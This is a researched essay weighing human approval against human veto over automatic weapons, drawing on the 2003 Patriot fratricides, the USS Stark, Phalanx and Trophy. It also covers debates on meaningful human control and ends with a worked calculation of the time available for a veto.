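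Riggs reports that Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further to the rear and had more time, so they examined the flight data first and held fire. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs relies on unnamed sources for these episodes. If they are accurate, crews with much the same training and equipment could hold fire despite a false missile symbol when they had either a little more time or a recent reason to doubt the system.

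Investigators have given two explanations for the missile track. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile, and Hawley wrote in 2007 that the F/A-18 had been misclassified. In his 2017 memoir, Hawley says instead that radar interference created a track where there was no object, and that the interceptors flew to the predicted spot, searched with their own seekers and found White's aircraft nearby. Scharre agrees, and suggests that the radars interfered with each other because the batteries were strung out along the road to Baghdad instead of spread over a wide area. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can replay the engagement to find out which explanation is right.

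Better identification might have saved White if the software misclassified his jet, but it could not have helped if the track was false, because he was already visible as a separate aircraft. Scharre writes that White's IFF was working and that the Patriot radar showed him as an aircraft. If the track was false, the apparent confirmation from two batteries was also much weaker evidence than it seemed, since radars that interfere with each other can produce the same error.

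### Blame, and the loss of authority to fire

Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) likewise told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft. These findings meant that soldiers could follow the rules correctly and still kill two allies. The RAF Board named the rules as a contributory factor.

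The Army was harder on the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. Its board of inquiry concluded that he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended that a general officer reprimand him for failing to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a mistake should have been plain at the time because its outcome is now known. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

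Alpha Battery's experience gives the Army's board some support, because it suggests the flight data could expose this kind of error. But Alpha's officers needed time to read the data. The tactical director would have had to read it while the interceptors were in flight, with two batteries and his own screen all indicating a real missile. Hawley's argument is stronger, at least on the public evidence.

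The Army's board also criticised the institution, and Hawley quotes its view that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls, only one of which concerned how crews supervised the weapon. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot's protocols, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly sorties.

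After White's death, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, which amounted to command by approval from a distant headquarters. Hawley argues that this took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so it is unknown how much the new rule would have weakened missile defence.

### Two out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. Hawley reports this as a fratricide rate of 18%. Scharre counts 12 engagements and three fratricides, or 25%, because he includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

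Neither percentage is a reliable error rate. Even if every engagement had carried the same independent risk of error, two errors in 11 would be consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 52% (95% confidence interval). But the engagements were not alike. By Scharre's account, the battery that shot down the Tornado also made 45% of the successful ballistic missile engagements, which would be four of the nine, so it accounts for almost half the sample. Commanders also changed the firing procedures between the two shootdowns.

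The main difficulty with the percentage is that it depends on how many missiles the enemy fires, which a larger sample would not solve. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%. If Iraq had fired none, the same two mistakes would have made it 100%. The count also leaves out correct decisions not to shoot. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot units let six other Iraqi missiles go because of where they were predicted to land.

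For an allied pilot, it is more useful to compare the two shootdowns with the number of sorties, about 41,000, which gives a rate of roughly one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. These figures make the software look much more accurate than the 18% figure does, but they also mean a crew could work for weeks without seeing the error they were there to catch.

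### Which failures were failures of the veto?

Most of the problems in 2003 would have been dangerous whichever default the crews had set. The table separates the problems by type.

| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and identification | Missile criteria too broad, no IFF reply, Mode 1 codes missing | Aircraft reportedly taken for a foe | False or misclassified missile track |
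| Communications | No data link to the battalion | Pilot did not know whose radar it was | Warnings about false tracks not shared |
| Command | Flight procedures ignored Patriot positions | Not known | An order to prepare set off a launch |
| Human control of the shot | Probably an approval, wrongly given | Possibly a veto with nobody there to use it | Standby removed, with seconds left to object |

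Several people outside the Patriot crew could have prevented the Tornado shootdown. McCarthy points out that the approach procedures for Ali Al Salem took no account of nearby Patriot batteries, and that battalion headquarters could have sent narrower missile criteria over the voice relay. Nobody told the aircrew that their IFF was silent, although a British missile unit at the base regularly checked departing aircraft. These failures of planning and communication left a young officer to make the last check with very little information.

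The F/A-18 case involves the veto more directly. The sensors produced the false track, but the launch happened because the officer giving the order overlooked the system's default. He thought the batteries would wait for a further decision, when only the standby setting was holding them back. To stop the launch once he removed that setting, the crew would have had to recognise the error and intervene almost at once, and they had no reason to think anything was wrong.

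None of the three incidents is a clear case of an operator who watched a countdown and let the system fire despite having good reason to doubt the target and enough time to act. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably gave the order themselves, the battery in the F-16 incident may have had nobody at its consoles, and the soldiers who killed White had seconds to question a launch that their commander did not know he had ordered.

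## The case for relying on a veto

People who favour command by veto usually have in mind an attack in which dozens of missiles or drones arrive together, few friendly aircraft are nearby, and people will die if the defence is slow. Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 were in the opposite situation, with far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles around them, which is close to the worst setting for a veto.

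### More targets than anyone can approve

Suppose a battery has one minute to fire at 20 incoming missiles, and its operator needs ten seconds to examine each one. Under command by approval she can authorise six launches, and the other 14 missiles arrive unopposed. Under a veto she can still examine only six, but the system fires at all 20, including the 14 that nobody has checked. A veto also lets her spend her minute on the tracks that look odd instead of the obvious ones.

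Hawley accepts this argument despite his criticism of Patriot. He writes that defence against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires near-autonomous operation, because the attack could overwhelm operators who are in the loop or "too closely on-the-loop". He uses the latter phrase for supervisors who distrust the automation too much to give it the freedom the situation demands. A crew that vetoes too readily can reintroduce the delay that the automatic mode was meant to remove.

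The war with Iran that began in February 2026 shows the scale of the problem. In The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* (2026), David Shank, a former head of the US Army's air defence school, cites a reported total of more than 1,500 missiles and drones fired at the United Arab Emirates in about four weeks, and says he was not surprised that some got through.

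That total averages one every 27 minutes, a rate at which a crew could easily approve each shot. The saturation argument depends on how many arrived at once, and Shank doesn't give that number. He also describes a human decision maker who directs a lower unit to engage a specific target, which sounds more like approval than veto. But he was describing the chain of command in general, not the setting at any console. The interview is good evidence that the defenders were under pressure, but it doesn't show that they needed automatic fire.

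### When a mistake costs only an interceptor

Most of the objects in such an attack have nobody aboard. If the software fires at a decoy, the defenders lose an interceptor, but a real missile that gets through may kill people.

Let *p* be the chance that a track is a real threat, *D* the harm if a real threat gets through, and *W* the harm of shooting at something that was not a threat. Assuming the interceptor works, firing causes less expected harm than holding fire when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a hit on the base would be 100 times worse than a wasted interceptor, the defenders should fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being real. If the object might be an airliner carrying more people than the missile would kill, the threshold rises above 50%. The argument therefore depends on assurance that no aircraft is among the targets.

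Even a wasted interceptor can be expensive. Shank says a Patriot PAC-3 costs $3 million to $5 million, while its target may cost $200,000. He is "very, very concerned" about American stocks. War planners estimate the day a given Patriot site will run out of interceptors. An interceptor spent on a decoy early in the war may not be available when a real missile arrives, which raises *W*. This matters much less for a defensive gun, whose ammunition is cheap.

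### The attack on the USS Stark

Delay can also kill the people a weapon is meant to defend. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and shoot at missiles by itself, but never fired a weapon. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel said his crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said they were switching it to automatic when the first missile struck.

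On Brindel's account, the Stark is a clear example of the harm that holding fire by default can do. The formal investigation of June 1987, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has since released, supports that reading less well. It found that Phalanx was still in stand-by and that the technician assigned to it had left the operations room on personal business. The crew were tracking the fighter, but the officer in charge assumed it would fly past. Just under five minutes passed between the fighter's turn towards the ship and the first hit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the ship also failed to manoeuvre into a position from which Phalanx could fire, so automatic mode alone might not have saved it.

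Supporters of a veto can fairly reply that an automatic default protects against inattention. But an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that Brindel would have been "derelict" to leave Phalanx on automatic, because so many friendly aircraft flew in the region. Automatic mode might have helped the Stark for a minute or two, but it would have endangered those aircraft for the rest of the patrol.

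### The decision made beforehand

These arguments are reasons for a weapon to fire when nobody responds, but they don't rebut the complaint that nobody has then decided to fire. Some supporters reply that a commander decided earlier, by choosing the mode, the area, the period and the types of target. On this view, the veto is only a backstop for cases the commander did not foresee.

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, develops this view in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point. He argues that the war in Ukraine has effectively ended the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement. Approval needs a working communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and jamming and massed drones take these away. He writes that an operator who approves a machine's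 targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He would rather hold commanders responsible for decisions they can make slowly and with adequate information.

One of these is the choice of what Carey calls a program, which covers the classes of target a weapon may engage, its rules of engagement and its level of autonomy. The other is a map on which commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and limit autonomy there for a fixed period. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a suitable safety rating could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell containing a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need direct human control.

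The drone carries the map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary even when jamming has cut its link. When the permitted period ends, it switches to its most restrictive mode. Armies already use kill boxes and no-fire areas in much the same way. There would also be a record of who approved each cell and when.

Carey draws on a proposal by David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Omand suggests that commanders assign weights to competing considerations, such as military effect, civilian harm and confidence in the identification. An AI system would then choose the action that scores best and log how it did so. If the system gets something wrong, "the commander who set the weights" is accountable. A commission Omand chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could program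 autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions, but he has changed his mind because AI has progressed since then.

Mary (Missy) Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, similarly argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people control an offensive weapon most meaningfully by deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. Her reason is that people under time pressure fail to weigh all the relevant information. Wood (2025) adds in the Texas National Security Review that the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants limits when, where and how commanders use autonomous weapons, but does not rule them out.

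But people also get settings wrong, even without time pressure. The criteria that made a Tornado look like an anti-radiation missile were set beforehand, and so was the automatic mode that the tactical director apparently forgot before Patriot shot down Nathan White's F/A-18. Weights would be harder to understand than either of those settings. A commander who counts civilian harm as ten times as important as military effect cannot easily predict what a drone will do at a particular crossroads. Omand's log would record the choice of weights, but not whether the commander could have foreseen the result.

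Carey's map is easier to check, since a commander can look at a cell and ask who is in it. It still depends on up-to-date knowledge of where civilians are, and he concedes that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". His criticism of hasty approvals also applies to hasty vetoes. If a few seconds is too short for a real decision, the settings provide nearly all the human control and the veto adds little.

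### Phalanx and vehicle protection

Many weapons in service are already based on this reasoning. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems.

Phalanx is among the simplest of these systems. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a US Navy article, describes such weapons as built to respond faster than humans can. Phalanx's software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits, which the crew can adjust by hand. In manual mode, the software recommends a shot and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the gun carries out the whole engagement, though the Federation of American Scientists notes that the design provides for manual override.

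Little else about that override is public. SIPRI assumes that such guns normally run under human supervision, but found too little information to compare the rules different forces apply. It also reports that the guns rarely have IFF, so the safety of friendly aircraft depends heavily on the crew's settings and on somebody stopping the gun. A Phalanx has fired on a friendly American jet at least once, according to the National Security Journal.

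Active protection systems for armoured vehicles leave even less time for a person to intervene. They detect an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile and fire a countermeasure at it, often a small rocket or a blast of pellets. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the minimum distance falls to 10 metres.

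All 17 models in SIPRI's survey can run the whole engagement without a human, because nobody could authorise or supervise it in time. A crew can override the system or shut it down, but in practice only in time to stop the next shot, so this is not strictly command by veto. Published details of the Israeli system Trophy suggest that on an unmanned vehicle it shuts down if the link to the remote operator fails. If so, its designers chose to leave the vehicle unprotected rather than let the weapon run with nobody able to switch it off.

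The main danger is to soldiers and civilians near the vehicle, and crews manage it through settings. The War Zone's *Images Emerge Of M1A2 Abrams Tank Equipped With Trophy Active Protection System* explains that a crew can turn Trophy off, or limit it to detection, on the side where infantry are walking. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reports that senior soldiers who tried out the Iron Fist system on the Bradley fighting vehicle similarly wanted its commander to be able to put chosen zones on standby while troops climb in and out. This would give the commander a better way to decide beforehand, since even a faster veto would be useless at these speeds.

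Some evidence suggests that these systems save lives. SIPRI notes that Israel reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when it used Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006, and that Trophy reportedly harmed no civilians in 2014. The two wars differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The United States had not fielded such a system by 2017, partly because of the risk to civilians and friendly troops. It has since fitted Trophy to Abrams tanks, and DOT&E reported that the system was effective in testing except at certain ranges and in certain kinds of engagement.

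Some critics of autonomous weapons accept an exception for defences like these. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, but would exempt time-critical defensive systems.

### An opponent that does not wait

In 2025 and 2026, supporters of greater autonomy increasingly based their case on how enemies behave. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a human at the "decide" step limits the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting to human speed, and an enemy that removes the human will act far faster. Omand makes the same case, asserting that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that use lethal force without a human in the loop. He asks readers to imagine a British or French warship with only seconds to respond to a drone swarm.

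Some government officials now make this argument too. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". According to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns, argued at a conference in Latvia that it must be possible to remove the human in some circumstances. His government had recently told a UN body that it had no autonomous weapons outside human supervision and no plans to develop any.

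The argument supports a veto in missile defence less than it seems to, because an incoming missile flies at the same speed whether a person or a program launched it, leaving the defender the same time to respond. A swarm whose drones reassign targets among themselves in flight is a partial exception, because it can upset a defender's plan after launch. An enemy's freedom from human checks matters much more in attack, where the side that finds and strikes the other first may win. But the figures in The Cipher Brief come from cyber security, where the typical time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. The article says that lethal weapons are a harder case and does not call for a rush to full autonomy.

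### Aircraft in the same sky

The case for a veto is weaker when missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air at the same time. In March 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. All six crew members survived, according to a US Central Command statement in Večernji list's *Tri američka aviona F-15 oborila kuvajtska protuzračna obrana*. The cause was still unclear when Cumhuriyet's *Kuveyt’te üç F-15 savaş uçağı nasıl düşürüldü?* reviewed the evidence. Anonymous sources had pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, while many experts suspected a Patriot battery.

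The F-15s therefore cannot count as victims of an automatic mode. Supporters can add that people also shoot down the wrong aircraft without one. Scripps News reported in *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) that an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the strait on 4 December 2026 after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though their Aegis system had correctly shown it climbing.

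That reply is fair but incomplete, because human error does not make an automatic shot at an aircraft any less harmful. Commanders can reduce the risk by giving the system the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, or by limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles. But over the Gulf in 2026, enemy drones and friendly jets were in the air together. These settings work best where a commander can keep friendly aircraft out of the area.

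### From defence to attack

Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* points out that most older weapons triggered by sensors were defensive, often fixed in place, close to their operators and limited to a narrow set of targets. An attack drone may have none of these features. It crosses ground its operators cannot see, looking for vehicles or people that are much harder to recognise than an object flying at a ship. Cummings, who favours decisions made in advance, thought in 2019 that they suited fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. For moving targets, she wanted proof that a weapon identifies them better than people do. Carey admits that choosing a program works better for a slow, defensive warship than for a fast swarm, whose correct settings may change from block to block. He offers his map as the remedy.

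Waiting is also usually less dangerous with an attack drone than with a ship's gun. A missile may kill the ship's crew within seconds if the gun holds fire, whereas a drone's target can usually be attacked later, unless it is about to shoot. A mistaken drone attack can also kill people on the ground, so the threshold for firing should be much higher than it is against a missile over the sea.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. Attack drones are most likely to operate alone where jamming has cut their links, and without a link nobody can veto a strike, which leaves the commander's settings as the only human control.

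## The case that a veto is control in name only

Critics argue that a veto may give people no real control over a weapon, even when the link works and somebody is at the console. Bode and Watts (2021) make the fullest case in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They are political scientists who want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they think diplomats have worried too much about future weapons and too little about air defences already in service.

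### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 countries have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons such as Phalanx, eleven are longer-range systems such as Patriot, and six defend against ballistic missiles. For each system they recorded its upgrades, what its software can do without a person, the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets it can handle at once. They treat the last two as rough signs of how much is left for the operator to do.

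They worked from public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' fact sheets and press reports. They warn that sellers may exaggerate or play down how automated a system is, and that a published capability doesn't show the rules crews follow when using it.

Several of the short-range weapons reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's S-400, a long-range system, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target and stop the shot in that time. These are the systems' fastest response times, though, and a crew may have longer if the radar detects the target far away.

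Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate at the speed of these systems, and their role has also become less meaningful over the decades. Engineers automated one task after another, mostly through modest upgrades, and operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it. Bode and Watts describe the remaining role as minimal but "impossibly complex". The operator has little to do until something goes wrong, and then has seconds to find a mistake in software she may not understand.

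They argue that armed forces now treat this as normal because it happened gradually and with little public debate. They call it an emerging norm, an unwritten but shared sense of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. They fear that diplomats will adopt it as the standard for acceptable control. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control, because they fire at munitions within tight limits and a person can override them.

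Patriot doesn't fit this history neatly, because it had an automatic mode from the start, though the Army used it more readily after 1991. The catalogue is better evidence that many countries own such weapons than that their officials have accepted a diminished human role, since some officials may never have thought about it.

Bode and Watts also examine five shootdowns: the two Patriot cases of 2003 and the losses of Iranian, Malaysian and Ukrainian airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Only one, the loss of Nathan White's F/A-18, clearly involved automatic fire. The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire at the Iranian airliner, and a person probably fired at the Tornado. Nobody has established which mode the launcher that shot down the Malaysian airliner was in, and Bode and Watts think the Iranian crew that shot down the Ukrainian airliner was probably operating in manual mode. The cases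 are good evidence that people make terrible decisions with highly automated weapons, but they count against approval about as much as against a veto. Because the study covers only failures, it cannot show how often crews stopped a wrong shot.

### A "warm body" at the console

Hawley makes a similar complaint from inside the US Army. American air defence systems must operate under "positive human control", but he says nobody has clearly defined the requirement. In his experience, officials and developers confidently declare that a system meets it even when there is little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

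British ministers have used similarly loose language. Bode and Watts quote Lord Astor of Hever, who told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even on defensive systems such as Phalanx. In automatic mode, Phalanx carries out the whole engagement by itself, so his statement holds in that mode only if switching the mode on counts as authorising every shot that follows.

Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A veto changes what happens only when the crew disagree with the machine, and it helps only if they are more likely to stop a wrong shot than a right one. A crew who never object have no effect on what the weapon fires at. A crew who object to one shot in ten at random add no judgement either, because they save one in ten of the friendly aircraft it would have fired at but also let through one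 in ten of the missiles.

Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people supervising a complex automated weapon, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. Yet he still supports near-autonomous fire against a saturation attack. These views are compatible if commanders accept that, for practical purposes, the software is firing alone during such an attack.

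### What would make control meaningful?

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Moyes (2016) explains in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that the full term refers to control "over individual attacks". Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* adds that people need control before, during and after a weapon's use, both at the lowest tactical level and over the operation as a whole.

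Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. They also hold that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts her, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Their proposed elements of control include accurate information and technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. On their view, an operator who stays silent under a veto has an even weaker claim to control than one who presses the button, because she has not had to do anything.

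In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give the human three jobs. As a "fail-safe actor" she prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive harm to them. As an "accountability attractor" she is someone a court can hold criminally responsible if the weapon does what would be a war crime. As a "moral agency enactor" she makes the decisions that affect people's lives, because a machine is not a moral agent.

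How a veto of a few seconds fares against these conditions depends heavily on the target. The table gives a rough assessment.

| Condition | Missile, with no aircraft nearby | Track that might be an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable technology | Often met, especially for ballistic missiles | Doubtful, since software handles ambiguous tracks badly |
| Accurate information | The operator needs little | Met only if she already has evidence besides the software's label |
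| Clear awareness of the attack | Possible for one missile, unlikely for twenty | Her silence does not show it |
| Fail-safe actor | Few mistakes would kill anyone | Met only if she already has a reason to doubt the track |
| Accountability attractor | The question seldom arises | She probably lacks the knowledge that guilt requires |
| Moral agency enactor | Nobody is aboard the target | Not met if nobody has considered the people aboard |

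Amoroso and Tamburrini draw much the same distinction. They would require a person to select each target, or to choose among targets that a program suggests, unless states agree on an exception. Even approving a target that the machine has picked would need an exception. They would consider an exception that allows a veto for weapons that only defend against objects such as shells and missiles, in a setting orderly enough for the software to handle. They worry about attack weapons getting faster until supervisors have "only the illusion of meaningful human control". They therefore argue against many vetoes but accept the one on Phalanx when the gun is firing at missiles.

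Bode and Watts are stricter about air defence. Besides the power to abort, they want the law to require that operators understand how the system picks targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around them, and that they can question the machine's choice. But an operator can acquire most of that understanding before any alert. An officer who knows that her software sometimes mistakes descending jets for anti-radiation missiles, and who has just heard that a Tornado is approaching, might well object within five seconds. A short window does not by itself make a veto meaningless, but it makes the operator rely on what she knew when the alert appeared.

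### Blame without control

Critics also say that a nominal veto is unfair to the person who holds it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a paper about civilian accidents, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019; preprint 2016) argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident despite having little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, but the crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the technology at their own expense.

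One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank and wrongly concluded that there was too much water. They then shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish points out that the control room was badly designed and that managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

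The operators at Three Mile Island overrode the plant's automatic safety system and made the accident worse because their instruments misled them. A missile crew with a misleading screen could likewise do harm by vetoing a shot at a real missile, as well as fail to veto a mistaken one.

On this argument, a person who fails to stop a weapon from firing deserves blame only if she could have known the shot was wrong and had time to act. If her screen shows a missile and she has a few seconds to decide, she may have neither the information nor the time. But because she was the last person who could have stopped the shot, investigators and reporters look at her first, and may never look at the people who wrote the software's criteria or chose automatic mode.

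Her position also seems hard to reconcile with the demand that a human should attract accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge, and an operator who trusted what her screen showed did not know that the target was friendly or civilian. The public may blame her even though no court could convict her. Her commander may also be able to plead ignorance, and then nobody would be criminally responsible.

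The record is mixed on whether operators end up with the blame. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an Army board recommended one reprimand, but nobody was disciplined, and the inquiries also faulted the institutions and equipment. The shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 fits Elish's description better. An Iranian commander said that the air defence network had repeatedly warned crews of incoming cruise missiles, and an Iranian report said that the operator had tried to get authorisation but could not get through. Iran's foreign minister nevertheless attributed the disaster to "human error", in a crisis that he blamed on the United States. If the crew were in manual mode, as seems likely, this was a hurried decision to fire. Operators who must approve each shot are at least as exposed to blame as those who hold only a veto, since they can be said to have fired the weapon.

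### Is a weak check better than none?

Defenders of the veto can reply that a check may be worth having even if crews almost never use it. Wrong shots are rare too, but one can kill hundreds of people, as when the Vincennes shot down an airliner with 290 aboard. The reporter Robert Riggs described Patriot crews in 2003 who doubted what their screens showed and held fire. It is unclear whether any of them was stopping an automatic launch, but they showed that people can sometimes catch the software's mistakes.

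Another reply is that critics look for responsibility in the wrong place. Merel Ekelhof, writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross (2018), observes that discussions of meaningful human control usually focus on the operator and the weapon at the moment of use. Commanders and designers make their decisions earlier. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss two philosophers who would hold commanders responsible. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where she can tell that the harm it does will be permissible, and that a commander who uses it anywhere else is to blame. Johannes Himmelreich says that a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order.

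Himmelreich's test works well for a ship alone at sea. If the captain switches the gun to automatic, it will fire at incoming missiles, and if she doesn't, it won't. The result is different for White's F/A-18, because the tactical director ordered launchers to ready, but in a similar situation without the missile track that order would have launched nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a commander has this kind of control only if she can be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind, which is hard when it is crowded and changing. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that commanders can always carry the responsibility, but it does not excuse a commander who has been told about a fault. Riggs reported that White's side had known about false missile tracks for weeks, and anyone who had heard those warnings and kept automatic mode on would have a weak excuse.

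Bode and Watts accept that limits on a weapon's targets and area of use contribute to control, but they consider supervision at the moment of attack decisive, partly because the limits can fail, as they have in past incidents. Supervision also failed in those incidents, so they are a poor reason for ranking supervision above the limits.

The critics' best argument that a weak check can be worse than none is that it may encourage riskier use. A commander who would never leave a fully autonomous weapon running among friendly aircraft might leave Patriot in automatic mode there because a person can veto its engagements. Bode and Watts borrow the phrase "ethical cover" to describe a human whose presence makes an almost fully automated act look like a human decision.

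A veto that stops few wrong shots can do more harm than good if it gives commanders even a little false confidence. Suppose the crew stop a fraction *v* of wrong shots, and the veto's existence leads commanders to multiply their risky use of automatic mode by *k*. The number of wrong shots that get through then changes by a factor of *k*(1 − *v*). If the crew stop 90% of them, commanders would have to increase risky use tenfold to cancel the benefit, but if the crew stop only 10%, an increase of about 11% is enough.

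There is little direct evidence that vetoes have this effect. The Army's overconfidence after 1991 was mostly confidence in the software. The standby setting of 2003 comes closer to direct evidence, since commanders relied on it for a second look while they kept batteries in automatic mode. But nobody knows whether they would have switched automatic mode off without the standby setting.

A weak veto is better than none if commanders would have used automatic fire anyway, but it may be worse if they would otherwise have held fire or required approval. A commander can test her reasoning by asking whether she would leave the weapon in automatic mode with nobody at the console. She might during a missile attack over an empty sea, but presumably not near a busy airport. If she wants to use automatic mode near the airport, relying on her crew's veto, she needs evidence that the crew can stop a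 wrong shot.

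## Is there enough time to intervene?

A crew can stop a wrong shot only if they have time to react before the interceptor leaves. That time depends mostly on how far away the radar detects the threat, how fast the threat flies, and how far out the interceptor has to meet it. It can range from zero to several minutes.

### Calculating the veto window

Suppose a missile is flying straight at an airfield whose defending radar and launchers are beside the runway. The radar detects the missile at distance *D*. The interceptor must hit it at least a distance *R* from the airfield, or the warhead may still cause damage there. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, calls *R* the keep-out range. For ballistic missiles it mainly uses a keep-out altitude, which this calculation ignores. The missile flies at speed *v*, the interceptor averages speed *u*, and the system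 needs *c* seconds to classify the track.

The missile reaches the keep-out range (*D* − *R*)/*v* seconds after the radar detects it. The interceptor needs *R*/*u* seconds to get there, so it has to leave at least that much earlier. The operator also cannot veto an engagement until the system has classified the track, which uses up another *c* seconds. The time left is the veto window, *W*:

*W* = (*D* − *R*)/*v* − *R*/*u* − *c*

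Suppose *D* is 100 km, *R* is 20 km, *v* is 1.5 km per second, *u* is 1 km per second and *c* is 8 seconds. The missile takes 53 seconds to reach the keep-out range. Subtracting 20 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 8 for classification leaves about 25 seconds. These are round numbers, not the performance of a real battery, although *How the Patriot Air Defense System Works*, a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty graphic by Herrera and Foltynova, gives the Patriot's radar range as 100 km.

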